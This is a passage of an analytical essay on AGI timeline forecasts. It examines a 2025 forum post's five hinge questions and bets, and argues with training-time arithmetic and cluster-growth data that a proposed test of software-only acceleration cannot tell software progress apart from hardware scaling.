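# Hinge questions for AGI timelines: using training times to separate software acceleration from hardware growth

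## Five hinge questions and the training-time test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people do. Forecasts of when such a system will arrive, known as timelines, differ by decades, partly because forecasters often extrapolate from different things. One extends a graph of computing power, while another points to how slowly earlier technologies spread through the economy, and it is hard to name an observation that would change either one's mind.

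In 2025 a post on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this debate takes place, tried to supply such observations. The post, *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty*, reduced the dispute to five questions with measurable answers and attached at least one bet to each. A hinge question is one whose answer would move a forecast of AGI's arrival by many years.

The author compared the arguments for short and long timelines. AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, represented the short-timelines camp. In it, AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass the people who built them. For the long-timelines camp, the author used essays by the forecaster Ege Erdil and by Arjun Ramani with a co-author whom the post calls Zhendong Zheng. This is probably Zhengdong Wang, with whom Ramani wrote a 2023 essay on why transformative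 AI is hard to achieve.

Under the post's scoring rule, optimistic answers to three of the five questions put the median forecast in 2026–2029, and pessimistic answers to any two push it past 2040. The rule contradicts itself when someone answers three questions optimistically and the other two pessimistically, because both results then apply. The author also admitted that the questions depend on one another. The rule is therefore best read as a rough statement of how much each answer matters, and the bets are more useful.

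### Training runs, clusters and software

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training is the computation that repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the model does well on its training data. A training run is one such computation from start to finish, and its wall-clock training time is how long that takes, without adding up the time across chips.

The amount of arithmetic in a run, called its training compute, is a separate quantity. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) put most of the largest publicly known models above 10^25 FLOP in September 2025, with some recent ones past 10^26. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that the industry uses as a standard for comparison, performs at best about 10^15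 operations a second. At that rate, one H100 would need about 3,000 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

Developers therefore divide the work of a run among many thousands of connected chips, which together are called a cluster. A company's stock of chips is usually much bigger than the cluster used for any one run, because the company also needs chips to serve customers and do experiments. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates OpenAI's stock at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, where an H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches one H100. The world total passed 15 million at about the same time, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

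Hardware scaling is growth in computing power from more chips or faster ones, and the two effects multiply. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the average AI chip will improve by a factor of 1.35 a year and that chip production will add a factor of 1.65. Together, these would increase the world's AI computing power about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027.

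Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability, due to better methods or data. The hinge-questions post cites a rate of 1.6× a year. At that rate, a result that required 10^26 FLOP one year would require about 6 × 10^25 the next. Systems gains come from getting more useful arithmetic per second out of existing chips, for instance by writing better code. Algorithmic progress and systems gains together make up software progress.

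Software progress alone is not unusual, since it went on for years before any AI system could help with it. Software-only acceleration means a rise in the *rate* of software progress that growth in computing hardware does not explain. Those who expect it usually expect it to come from AI doing AI research. For example, a jump from 1.6 to 5 a year with the same chips would be acceleration, while a steady 1.6 a year for a decade would not.

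### The bets on money, growth and caution

Four of the five questions have little to do with software directly. One is which trend a forecaster should extend into the future. People with short timelines extend training compute, algorithmic progress or benchmark scores. Those with longer timelines argue that Nvidia's data-centre revenue, the best public proxy for the hardware companies actually install, stopped growing exponentially after the launch of ChatGPT. The author thought this proxy was flawed but based the bet on it. Under the bet's terms, hardware growth is still exponential if, by the fourth quarter of 2026, both that revenue and the combined AI capital spending of Google, Meta, OpenAI and others have doubled in a year.

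The bet on Nvidia's revenue is very close. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, rising 110 per cent on the year to $107.6 billion. But most of the calendar quarter that the bet names falls in Nvidia's next quarter, when data-centre revenue must reach $124.6 billion to double the year-earlier figure of $62.3 billion given in Wealth Professional's *Nvidia’s AI boom tests how long investors can ride the trade*. According to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), the company expects total revenue of $130 billion for that quarter, plus or minus 3 per cent. If data centres keep their present share of about 93 per cent, they will bring in about $121 billion, slightly less than a doubling requires.

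For capital spending, the answer depends on whose count is used. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds Oracle and finds that spending more than doubled, from $105.8 billion a year earlier to $230.4 billion. Oracle alone cannot explain the difference, because Fitzgerald's growth rate implies that the other four companies had already spent about $114 billion a year earlier, more than PYMNTS Intelligence found for all five. The two must define spending differently, perhaps partly because Fitzgerald includes Amazon's finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Neither count includes OpenAI, which the bet names. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports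 that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year. Whichever way the last quarter comes out, growth of 80 to 120 per cent a year is hard to reconcile with a curve that had already bent.

Another question is how efficiently, and how suddenly, computing power turns into economic value. The post cites Erdil's figure that AI in 2025 earned about $10,000 per H100 per year, roughly the world's GDP per head. On the short-timeline view, this could change abruptly once AI systems become more reliable than a typical worker, because a developer pays to train a model once and can then run any number of copies cheaply. On the long-timeline view, the cost of using models has been going up because newer ones need ten to a thousand times as many reasoning tokens (pieces of text a model generates while working towards an answer). The bet is on whether revenue per deployed H100 will exceed $100,000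 by the end of 2027.

There is no official series for this number, and one reader of the post asked whether the $10,000 was an average over all AI or the earnings of the marginal chip. Rents are a loose guide, since they show what a chip's user pays rather than what the user earns with it. The rate in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) comes to about $24,000 a year for a chip rented without a break, or about a quarter of the bet's threshold. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* relays a report that H100 rents have risen 35 per cent since January 2026. The essay *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* estimates that an H100 able to run a human-level software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year. The Decoder reported that by January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, so whoever settles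 the bet will probably have to use H100-equivalents.

Another question is whether AI must automate everything before growth takes off, or whether half is enough. Ramani and his co-author rely on the economist William Baumol's argument that when some sectors become very productive and others don't, the slow ones hold back the whole economy. They say electricity and the internet each made particular sectors about a thousand times more productive, yet added less than one percentage point to the growth of GDP per head in the leading economies. The other camp replies that cheap cognitive labour would design the robots, batteries and power plants that remove the physical bottlenecks. The bet is on whether any G7 country will achieve three straight years of 6 per cent real growth in GDP per head before general-purpose robots that can handle objects are common. No G7 country has grown that fast since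 Japan's postwar boom, and none is close to it in 2026. Even a run that began in January 2027 could not be complete before the end of 2029.

The fifth question concerns slowdowns caused by safety worries, regulation and supply chains. The main bet is that by January 2028 at least one of the top three AI developers will publicly delay a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) by six months or more for safety reasons. The author added a bet that American data centres' backlogs for electric power will fall below six months by 2027 while export controls stay as strict as in 2024. The safety bet is open until its deadline and is slow to settle, because a release that a developer held back in the autumn of 2026 could not meet the six-month condition before the spring of 2027.

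### Software against hardware

The remaining question, which the post lists second, is whether AI can improve inside existing data centres faster than the physical economy can deliver new chips, power and cooling. If it can't, AI can advance only about as fast as factories and power stations allow, and the other bets are a fair guide to the pace. If it can, capability could double several times while the hardware figures hardly change.

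The short-timeline case starts from AI systems that do research work. The author's 2025 examples were coding agents such as Devin and Claude Code, which could complete medium-sized software projects. If such an agent finds a better compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) or a better curriculum (the choice and order of training data), the next model is more capable for the same training compute. That model is also a better researcher, so it finds the next improvement sooner. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. The author thought that, on this view, code alone might keep doubling capability for a year or two. The author also lists better chip designs, but these don't really belong there, since a new design has no effect until a factory has made the chips.

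According to the post, Erdil replies that every major algorithmic breakthrough so far took between a thousand and a hundred thousand GPU-days of brute-force experiment, a GPU-day being one AI chip running for one day. The examples are attention (the mechanism by which a model relates the words in its input to each other), reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's judgements of a model's answers) and mixture routing (sending each piece of input through only a part of the model). If new ideas come from experiments, and experiments need chips, then even a thousand tireless AI researchers will have to wait for the same hardware as human researchers did. Research speed would then be limited by experiment compute, the computing power that a developer spends on research rather than on the final training run.

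A hundred thousand GPU-days is a lot of compute for a university, but OpenAI could supply it in less than an hour and a half with the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to it. The older breakthroughs also ran on chips much slower than an H100, so the same work would take even less time. The compute used to develop past successful ideas therefore doesn't, by itself, show that a large developer is short of experiment compute. Erdil's conclusion follows only if researchers must also try many failed ideas for each one that works, or can trust an experiment only when its scale is close to that of the final model. Both are plausible, but economic models of AI research disagree about them.

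The author leaned towards Erdil, partly because AI agents in early 2025 still failed at chores like booking a round-trip flight with a choice of seat. By the accounts the author had seen, Devin succeeded at real tasks between 5 and 20 per cent of the time. The author argued that if AI could not yet replace a travel clerk, it was premature to claim that it would soon automate nearly all remote work. Developers have since replaced those products several times, so this argument is dated. A second argument, that developers will run out of high-quality text to train on within the decade, does not depend on the state of any product. Kokotajlo's group has meanwhile turned to a more direct measure. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) starts from an estimate of how much AI speeds up coding and extends the trend.

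### The test and the objection to it

The author proposed settling the software question with a test based on wall-clock training time. The fastest training runs of mid-2027 would have to finish in a quarter of the time that "equally large runs" had needed a year and a half before, and developers would have to manage this without a "node shrink below four nanometres". The author wrote that this result would be strong evidence that software-only acceleration is real, and that a shortage of compute or real-world experiments is not holding AI researchers back much.

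A fall to one quarter in eighteen months means that training time halves every nine months. The phrase about nanometres refers to the chips' manufacturing process. Each generation of the process, or node, is named after a nominal length, and a smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area and a faster chip. The author evidently added this condition to rule out better hardware as the cause, reasoning that only software would then remain.

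One reader commented that the time for equally large runs could easily shrink by three quarters "for banal reasons like larger training clusters", and asked why this would be evidence of software-only acceleration at all. The objection is sound, because the condition on nanometres restricts the type of chip but not the number. A training run is a fixed amount of arithmetic that a developer can divide among chips, so four times as many chips of the same type, running the same code, will finish it in roughly a quarter of the time. Growth on that scale is plausible, since AI 2027's own hardware forecast implies that the world's AI computing power grows about 3.4-fold in eighteen months.

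The condition works badly even as a restriction on the type of chip. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips are both made on versions of a four-nanometre process, so a developer could switch from Hopper to the much faster Blackwell and still meet the condition. But Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, uses three-nanometre chips, and Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it had shipped. If the fastest runs of mid-2027 use Vera Rubin, the condition fails, and the test, read strictly, is inconclusive however short those runs are.

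Someone has since opened five markets on the prediction site Manifold, one for each question. The market for the software question is on training time, so people are already forecasting the result of a test that cannot distinguish between its two main explanations. The baseline runs date from eighteen months before mid-2027, around the start of 2026, so they are over, and the developers who carried them out know how long they took. The 2027 runs have not happened yet, so there is still time to decide which earlier runs should serve as the baseline and in what respect a 2027 run must match them to count as "equally large".

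## Choosing what two equally large runs have in common

*Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* does not define the "equally large runs" that its test compares. The phrase could mean that the two models have the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that are set during training), that the runs do the same amount of arithmetic, or that the finished models are equally good. The choice matters because a better training method can shorten the run under some of these definitions but has no effect on its length under the most natural one.

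### The training-time equation

Let C be the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, F the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, which is the share of that peak speed that the run turns into useful arithmetic. The cluster then does N × F × U useful operations a second, and the elapsed time T is the work divided by the speed:

T = C / (N × F × U)

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* uses the same relation in reverse, multiplying training time, number of chips, peak speed per chip and utilisation to estimate the compute of runs whose developers did not report it.

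Anyone who knows the size of the model and the amount of training data can also count the operations directly. To process one token of text, a model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6 × P × D operations.

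So far nothing in the equation reflects how good the training method is. Let C0 be the compute that some reference method needs to reach a given capability, and let A be algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which a newer method cuts that compute. Then C = C0 / A, and

T = C0 / (A × N × F × U)

Software progress mostly affects A and U, while N depends only on hardware. F depends mostly on hardware too, but also on the number format, because a chip has a different peak speed for each one. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format BF16 and at 1,979 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8. A developer who manages to train a model well in FP8 instead of BF16 doubles F without buying new hardware.

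A utilisation figure depends on which peak speed it is measured against and whether it counts repeated work. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a measured speed of 558 trillion operations a second on each H100, which is 56 per cent of Nvidia's peak but 70 per cent of the 794.5 trillion that one engineering handbook lists as achievable. Either percentage gives the right duration if F is the peak speed it was calculated from. *MLSYSIM* (2026) cites a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips with 57.8 per cent hardware utilisation but only 46.2 per cent model utilisation. Such gaps usually arise because a run discards intermediate results to save memory and computes them again later. Hardware utilisation includes the repeated operations and model utilisation leaves them out, so only model utilisation fits a C of 6 × P × D. The formula for training time in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale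 Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses 8 instead of 6 because it counts the repeated work, which makes its figure for the size of the same run a third larger.

### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It is an old model by now, but Meta published nearly everything the equation requires, which developers of frontier models seldom do. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to the technical note *Llama 3.1*. Six times the product is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the compute budget in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, with a utilisation of between 38 and 43 per cent depending on the stage. For 16,384 chips at 41 per cent in BF16, the equation gives

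T = 3.8 × 10^25 / (16,384 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.41) ≈ 5.7 million seconds, or about 66 days.

Meta's own accounts imply a somewhat longer run. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card that covers all three sizes of the model, lists 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B version, which is 78 days on 16,384 chips. Interruptions may explain up to seven days of the difference, since Meta reports that more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time went into useful training. The other five could be fine-tuning, abandoned attempts or something else that Meta included in the total. If all those chip-hours belong to the run, it took longer than 78 days, because Meta did part of the work on only 8,192 chips. The whole job would have taken 126 days on 8,192 chips at 43 per cent utilisation.

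The equation is more accurate for a simpler case, the older LLaMA 65B. Meta trained that model on 1.4 trillion tokens with 2,048 A100 chips at about 49 per cent utilisation. The equation gives a training time of 20 days, and Meta reported approximately 21.

### Four meanings of equal size

Suppose a new method needs half the compute for the same result, so A = 2. If a developer applies it to the Llama run on the same chips at the same utilisation, how long the run takes depends on what "equally large" means.

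| What the two runs share | What can change the elapsed time | Llama run with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Number of tokens, N, F, U | 33 days with half the tokens, 66 with all of them |
| Compute | N, F, U | 66 days |
| Loss | A, N, F, U | 33 days |
| Capability | A, N, F, U | 33 days, if the saving holds for the chosen benchmark |

Equal parameters is the loosest of these definitions, because it doesn't fix the amount of data. *UberWeb* (2026) lists three open models with 8 billion parameters. Their developers trained one on 1 trillion tokens, Llama on 15 trillion and Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion, so compute varies 36-fold among models of the same nominal size. With the new method, a developer could halve Llama's tokens and train an equally good model in 33 days, or keep all the tokens and train a better one in 66. A developer who chose 36 trillion tokens would need about 153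 days, however good the method was.

With equal compute, the better method makes no difference to the elapsed time. The developer still spends C, but each operation now achieves as much as A operations did under the reference method. The run therefore reaches a capability for which the reference method would have needed A × C, and this larger amount takes the place of C0:

T = (A × C) / (A × N × F × U) = C / (N × F × U)

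When the two runs use equal compute, A cancels. The whole benefit of the new method is then a better model, which the old method would have needed 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP and 132 days to produce. People usually measure the size of a training run by its compute, so most would probably read the test this way. But then half of the post's own case for software acceleration doesn't affect the result, because a better compiler shortens the run by raising U, while a better curriculum raises A without changing the duration.

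Raising U alone could not cut the time to a quarter from a starting point like Llama's, because four times 41 per cent is 164 per cent and no chip can exceed its own peak. Most other large runs would face the same limit, since Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the organisation fills in its database of models, puts their typical utilisation at 30 to 50 per cent. Switching from BF16 to FP8 doubles F, but the Llama run would still have to reach 82 per cent of the FP8 peak, and Epoch AI considers anything over 75 per cent very unlikely even on a single chip. So if the test compares runs with equal compute, and the baseline run resembles Llama's, a fall to one quarter would point to more or faster chips, which is nearly the opposite of what the post's author wanted to infer from it.

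An outsider would also struggle to confirm that two runs used equal compute, because the uncertainty in compute estimates can exceed the factor of four that the test is meant to detect. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent confidence interval for each of its estimates, and even for those it labels "confident" the interval extends to a factor of three in each direction. For GPT-4, whose developer published no figures, it is a factor of about 31.

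Requiring equal loss brings A back into the calculation. Loss measures a model's error in predicting text that was not in its training data. If the 2027 run has to reach only the loss of the earlier one, C0 stays the same, the new method needs half of it, and the run takes 33 days. The developer would probably not keep the old model's size, though. In small-scale experiments, Meta's researchers found that the best number of training tokens grows as compute to the power of 0.53. If the same rule held for the new method, the model that matched Llama's loss with the least compute would have about 290 billion parameters and be trained on 10.8 trillion tokens. The two runs would then have equal loss, but the new one would use fewer parameters and less compute.

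Losses are also hard to compare between developers. Developers usually report loss per token, and tokens differ in length. Llama 3's tokens hold 3.94 characters of English on average, against 3.17 for Llama 2's, so each one is harder to predict even if the model is no worse. Comparing the two runs would require measuring loss per character on the same test text.

Equal capability, meaning the same score on some test of what the model can do, is closest to what forecasters care about, but it is also the least stable. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* describes how the halving time for required compute can differ tenfold depending on the score that researchers choose as the threshold. Part of the reason is the shape of the curve that relates a model's error on the correct answers to its score. Meta's researchers fitted an S-shaped curve when they predicted Llama's results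 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Near the top of such a curve, a big difference between models barely changes the score. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 70B scored 92.9 per cent on ARC-Challenge and the 405B model 96.1, although the smaller model took only about a sixth of the compute. Someone who treated those scores as roughly equal would infer a sixfold saving in compute even though the method had not improved. The mistake would be more obvious on the harder MMLU-Pro, where the same two models scored 53.8 and 61.6.

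The result also depends on the direction of the comparison. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* distinguishes the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match 2024 models from the compute that 2024 methods would save in matching 2020 models. The two can differ because an old method may get worse relative to the new one as runs grow. The training-time test concerns the saving, because it measures how fast a 2027 method could reproduce a model from around the start of 2026.

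### What blurs the size of a current model

Llama 3.1 405B is an easy example because it is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that Meta chose this design over a mixture of experts for stable training. A mixture of experts uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. Compute depends on these active parameters, and both Epoch AI and *UberWeb* count only those. A model with 405 billion total parameters, a tenth of them active, would be as large as Llama by total parameters but would need only a tenth of the compute for the same tokens. At the same utilisation, it would finish training in under seven days.

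The formula 6 × P × D works less well for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The formula covers the tokens that a model trains on but misses those that it generates and the developer then discards. Meta used a simple, related procedure to fine-tune Llama, in which the model generated between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt and Meta kept the best. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating 10 to 30 answers takes 20 to 60 operations per parameter for each token of answer length, while training on the chosen answer requires six. Generation therefore used roughly three to ten times as much compute as training on the chosen answers. This hardly mattered for Llama, because fine-tuning was tiny beside 15.6 trillion tokens of ordinary training,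 but it matters for reasoning models, whose developers put far more compute into reinforcement learning.

Generation also runs at a different utilisation. A model writes one token at a time, so chips tend to spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory instead of calculating. A run that mixes generation with training has no single U, so the equation has to be applied to each stage separately and the times added. Software can speed up one stage without speeding up the other. Meta more than doubled the speed of its answer generation with PagedAttention, a way of managing the chips' memory, but this did not improve the utilisation of the main run.

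A model can also benefit from compute that its developer spent on a different model. In distillation, for example, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, its teacher. If a student of Llama's 405B model matches it after 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP of training, the student's run takes 33 days, the same as if someone had found a method with A = 2. But training the teacher had already taken 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the two runs together used 50% more compute than the original run alone, even before counting the compute used to generate the teacher's text. Epoch AI includes an earlier model's compute in a new model's total if the earlier model is a component of the new one. A teacher is not a component in the ordinary sense, so Epoch AI probably leaves its compute out.

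### Where a run begins and ends

Measuring elapsed time requires a start and an end, and neither is obvious. Meta trained the 405B model in three stages: the main stage, another on about 800 billion tokens of longer texts, and a brief final one in which it lowered the size of each adjustment to zero. It then did six rounds of fine-tuning, collecting new judgements from human annotators for each. The equation describes the run fairly well if timing stops after the three stages, but timing until the model is ready for release adds weeks of human work that the equation leaves out. AI graders could shorten that work considerably without changing N, F, U or A.

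Short interruptions make little difference to a run's measured length. Meta counted 466 of them during a 54-day stretch of the main training, more than eight a day. Most were unexpected and came from faulty hardware. Useful training still filled over 90 per cent of the time, so including or excluding the stops changes the result by a tenth at most. A serious restart can matter much more, because a developer who abandons a month of training and goes back to an earlier saved copy can report either the successful part alone or the whole effort. For a run of Llama's length, the two figures differ by almost half.

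The worst case is a model made by training an existing base model further, as developers often do. Epoch AI adds the base model's compute to the new model's total. This is reasonable for measuring size, but a training time counted only from the start of the new phase leaves out all the time spent training the base model. Ten more days of training on a base as big as Llama 3.1 405B would count as a run larger than Llama's own, finished in well under the 16 or 17 days that a fall to one quarter requires.

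## How cluster growth and faster chips shorten training

If two training runs use the same compute, one can be shorter only if it has more chips, faster chips or better utilisation. The number and speed of chips have both grown steadily for years, and together they have grown fast enough to meet the test's threshold without software improvements.

### Twice as many chips, each twice as fast

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, measured this growth with data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. They define an AI supercomputer as a system on one campus that can train large models and has at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading system of its time. They fitted trends to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started operating. The peak 16-bit speed of these systems grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips and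 the speed of each chip contributed about equally, each growing 1.6-fold a year. Among the leading systems, Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, had the most chips in 2019, with 27,648. By March 2025 xAI's Colossus had the most, with 200,000.

The test allows eighteen months, or one and a half years. In that time, a cluster whose speed grows 2.5-fold a year becomes faster by a factor of

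2.5^1.5 ≈ 3.95

The test requires training time to fall by a factor of four, halving every nine months. Pilz and colleagues report that hardware performance doubles at the same rate, so a developer whose clusters kept up with that trend would pass the test using the same training code as before.

For example, the training-time equation gives 66 days for Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. After eighteen months on the trend, a comparable cluster would have about 33,000 chips, each twice as fast. The same 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would then take 16 or 17 days.

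The uncertainty in the trend makes little difference, since the 90 per cent confidence interval for annual growth, 2.4 to 2.7, gives a factor of 3.7 to 4.4 over eighteen months. For company-owned systems, which frontier developers use for training, the central estimate is 2.7 a year, and the Llama run would take 15 days. A more serious weakness is that the dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs. Chip speed also rises in jumps, as new generations replace old ones, so growth over a particular eighteen months can be much higher or lower than average.

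A developer may not need a new cluster to shorten training. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the largest company systems consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs of the day required. Some of that gap is theoretical, because they count each chip's speed in its fastest number format, but a developer could still have made a run several times shorter by using more of an existing cluster.

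Published run lengths already include a case like the one in the comment on *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty*. Epoch AI's table of training times lists Falcon-180B, a model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and 180 days. ByteDance's MegaScale production run, published less than six months later, used 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP and took 21 days. Training time fell to less than an eighth, which is twice the reduction the test requires, in a third of the time. Falcon's developer used at most 4,096 A100 chips at once, while ByteDance built MegaScale to train on more than 10,000 chips, so cluster size explains a large part of the difference, and nobody took the drop as a sign that AI was improving itself.

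### The clusters of 2026 and 2027

More recent data show the largest sites growing even faster. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had risen 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. At that rate, capacity grows sixfold in eighteen months and the Llama run takes 11 days. The estimate rests on only ten data points from a handful of sites, whose capacity Epoch AI mostly estimated from satellite images, permits and public statements. When it varied the data at random to reflect the likely errors, most of the growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. Even at 2.3-fold a year, capacity grows 3.5-fold in eighteen months.

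But construction plans for the period the bet covers fall short of the trend. The largest site in late December 2025 was Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, with the equivalent of 470,000 H100s. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), would reach 1.1 million in July 2026, and that no site would be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. On that projection, the capacity of the largest site will have grown only about 2.3-fold by mid-2027. If the baseline and the later run each used the whole of the largest site at the time, hardware alone would cut training time to 43 per cent of the baseline, which is not enough to pass.

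Moving the window by a few months changes the answer. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, should reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, 4.6 times the record of late May 2026. The choice of developer also matters. Colossus 2 had 280,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, so its growth to 1.1 million is nearly fourfold. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 at the end of 2025 and was due to reach a million, four times as many, in November 2026. If OpenAI trained a baseline model on all of Abilene in early 2026 and repeated the run there in mid-2027, it could meet the threshold with hardware alone, even though the world record had grown by much less.

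These are the capacities of buildings, which may differ from the capacity available to one training run. Epoch AI warns that a developer might not use a whole data centre for one run, even if all its servers are connected. A developer could also link several campuses into one cluster, although this is still uncommon and developers have demonstrated it only below frontier scale. The computing power available to one run therefore depends partly on the developer's total stock. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. A developer whose stock grew at that rate could repeat a training run in an eighth of the time eighteen months later, using the same share of its stock.

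Chip sales have grown at a similar pace to the leading clusters. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. By its figures, the total stock has grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but a stock cannot keep growing faster than the sales that add to it. Unless sales growth speeds up again, the stock's growth will slow towards 2.5-fold a year, which would still quadruple the stock in eighteen months.

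More chips and better chips often arrive together. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives the example of the TPUs that Broadcom makes for Google. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number shipped rose by about 65 per cent, to roughly 800,000, while their combined computing power doubled, so the average chip shipped became about 1.2 times as powerful. An outsider who knew only the number of chips in a Google cluster would miss this improvement.

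### Number formats, utilisation and failures

Number formats with fewer bits make rounding cruder, but they raise a chip's peak speed because it can fit more multiplying circuits into the same area and move numbers faster. Developers have moved from 32-bit formats to 16-bit ones and, more recently, partly to 8-bit ones. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of company systems grew 2.7-fold a year in 16-bit formats, but 3.0-fold a year counting each chip at its fastest format. The switch to faster formats therefore added a factor of about 1.1 a year, which compounds to slightly less than one doubling over the study's six years.

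Individual developers get that gain in jumps. One that switches from 16 to 8 bits can get nearly the whole doubling at once, though it may keep some calculations in 16 bits because rounding errors would spoil them. If a baseline run used 16 bits and the later one 8, the switch could supply up to half of what the test requires. Some developers switched too early for it to affect this bet. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, did most of the arithmetic for training its V3 model in 8 bits in 2024. The next step is 4 bits. Nvidia rates its B300, a recent Blackwell chip, at about 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, roughly three times its 8-bit speed. If developers learn to do most of their training in 4 bits by 2027, they will save a lot of training time on chips they already own.

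Such a saving would be a systems gain, and so software progress, but it wouldn't show that software progress had accelerated. The change happens once for each format and depends on circuits that the chip's designers included years earlier.

Utilisation has much less room to grow. Raising it from 30 to 50 per cent, the bottom and top of the typical range, makes a run 1.7 times as fast. Meta's utilisation fell from about 49 per cent for LLaMA 65B to between 38 and 43 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on a much larger cluster of faster chips. Pilz and colleagues assume 40 per cent for every year. Keeping chips busy gets harder as their number and speed increase, so engineers may have to improve the code considerably just to hold utilisation steady.

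Reinforcement learning may be an exception, because it involves generating a lot of text, which has quickly become faster. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak speed therefore delivered about 1.8 times as much output. Better software is probably one cause, but newer chips also have faster memory, which helps generation more than it helps ordinary training. The whole gain therefore can't be counted as software progress.

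Eliminating failures offers the smallest saving in time, since it would have shortened Meta's run by at most a tenth. On a larger cluster, failures are more likely to lengthen the run. Meta's 16,384 chips ran for about two and a half hours between stops. If each chip failed at the same rate, a cluster with four times as many would run for less than 40 minutes between stops. Meta's figures imply that stops lasted at most 17 minutes on average. With stops of that length, the larger cluster would be idle about 30 per cent of the time. Developers can prevent this by saving copies of the model more often and replacing faulty machines automatically, but these measures only preserve the gain from extra chips.

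### Why four times the chips may not cut the time to a quarter

Even if chips never failed, adding more of them could shorten training only so far, because training is partly sequential. A developer divides the training text into batches. The chips share the work of processing a batch, then combine their results and adjust the model's parameters. They can't start on the next batch until that adjustment is finished, because each adjustment depends on the result of the previous one.

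Llama 3.1 405B trained on batches of 16 million tokens for most of its run. At that batch size, training on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about a million adjustments to the model's weights, and a 66-day run allows nearly six seconds for each. To finish in a quarter of the time with the same batch size, four times as many chips would have to complete each adjustment in about a second and a half. Each chip would process only a quarter as much text per batch, but the time it spends exchanging results with the others would shrink much less. Meta saw a mild version of this problem when it doubled the cluster from 8,192 to 16,384 chips and kept the batch size the same. Utilisation fell from 43 to 41 per cent, so twice the chips made training 1.9 times as fast.

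The alternative is to make the batches larger, so that there are fewer adjustments. This works well at first, because a larger batch gives a more accurate indication of how each parameter should change. Beyond some point the indication is already accurate and additional text in the batch is mostly wasted. Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described this trade-off in 2018 with a simple formula. If B is the batch size and Bc is a critical batch size that depends on the task, then

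adjustments needed = minimum × (1 + Bc / B)

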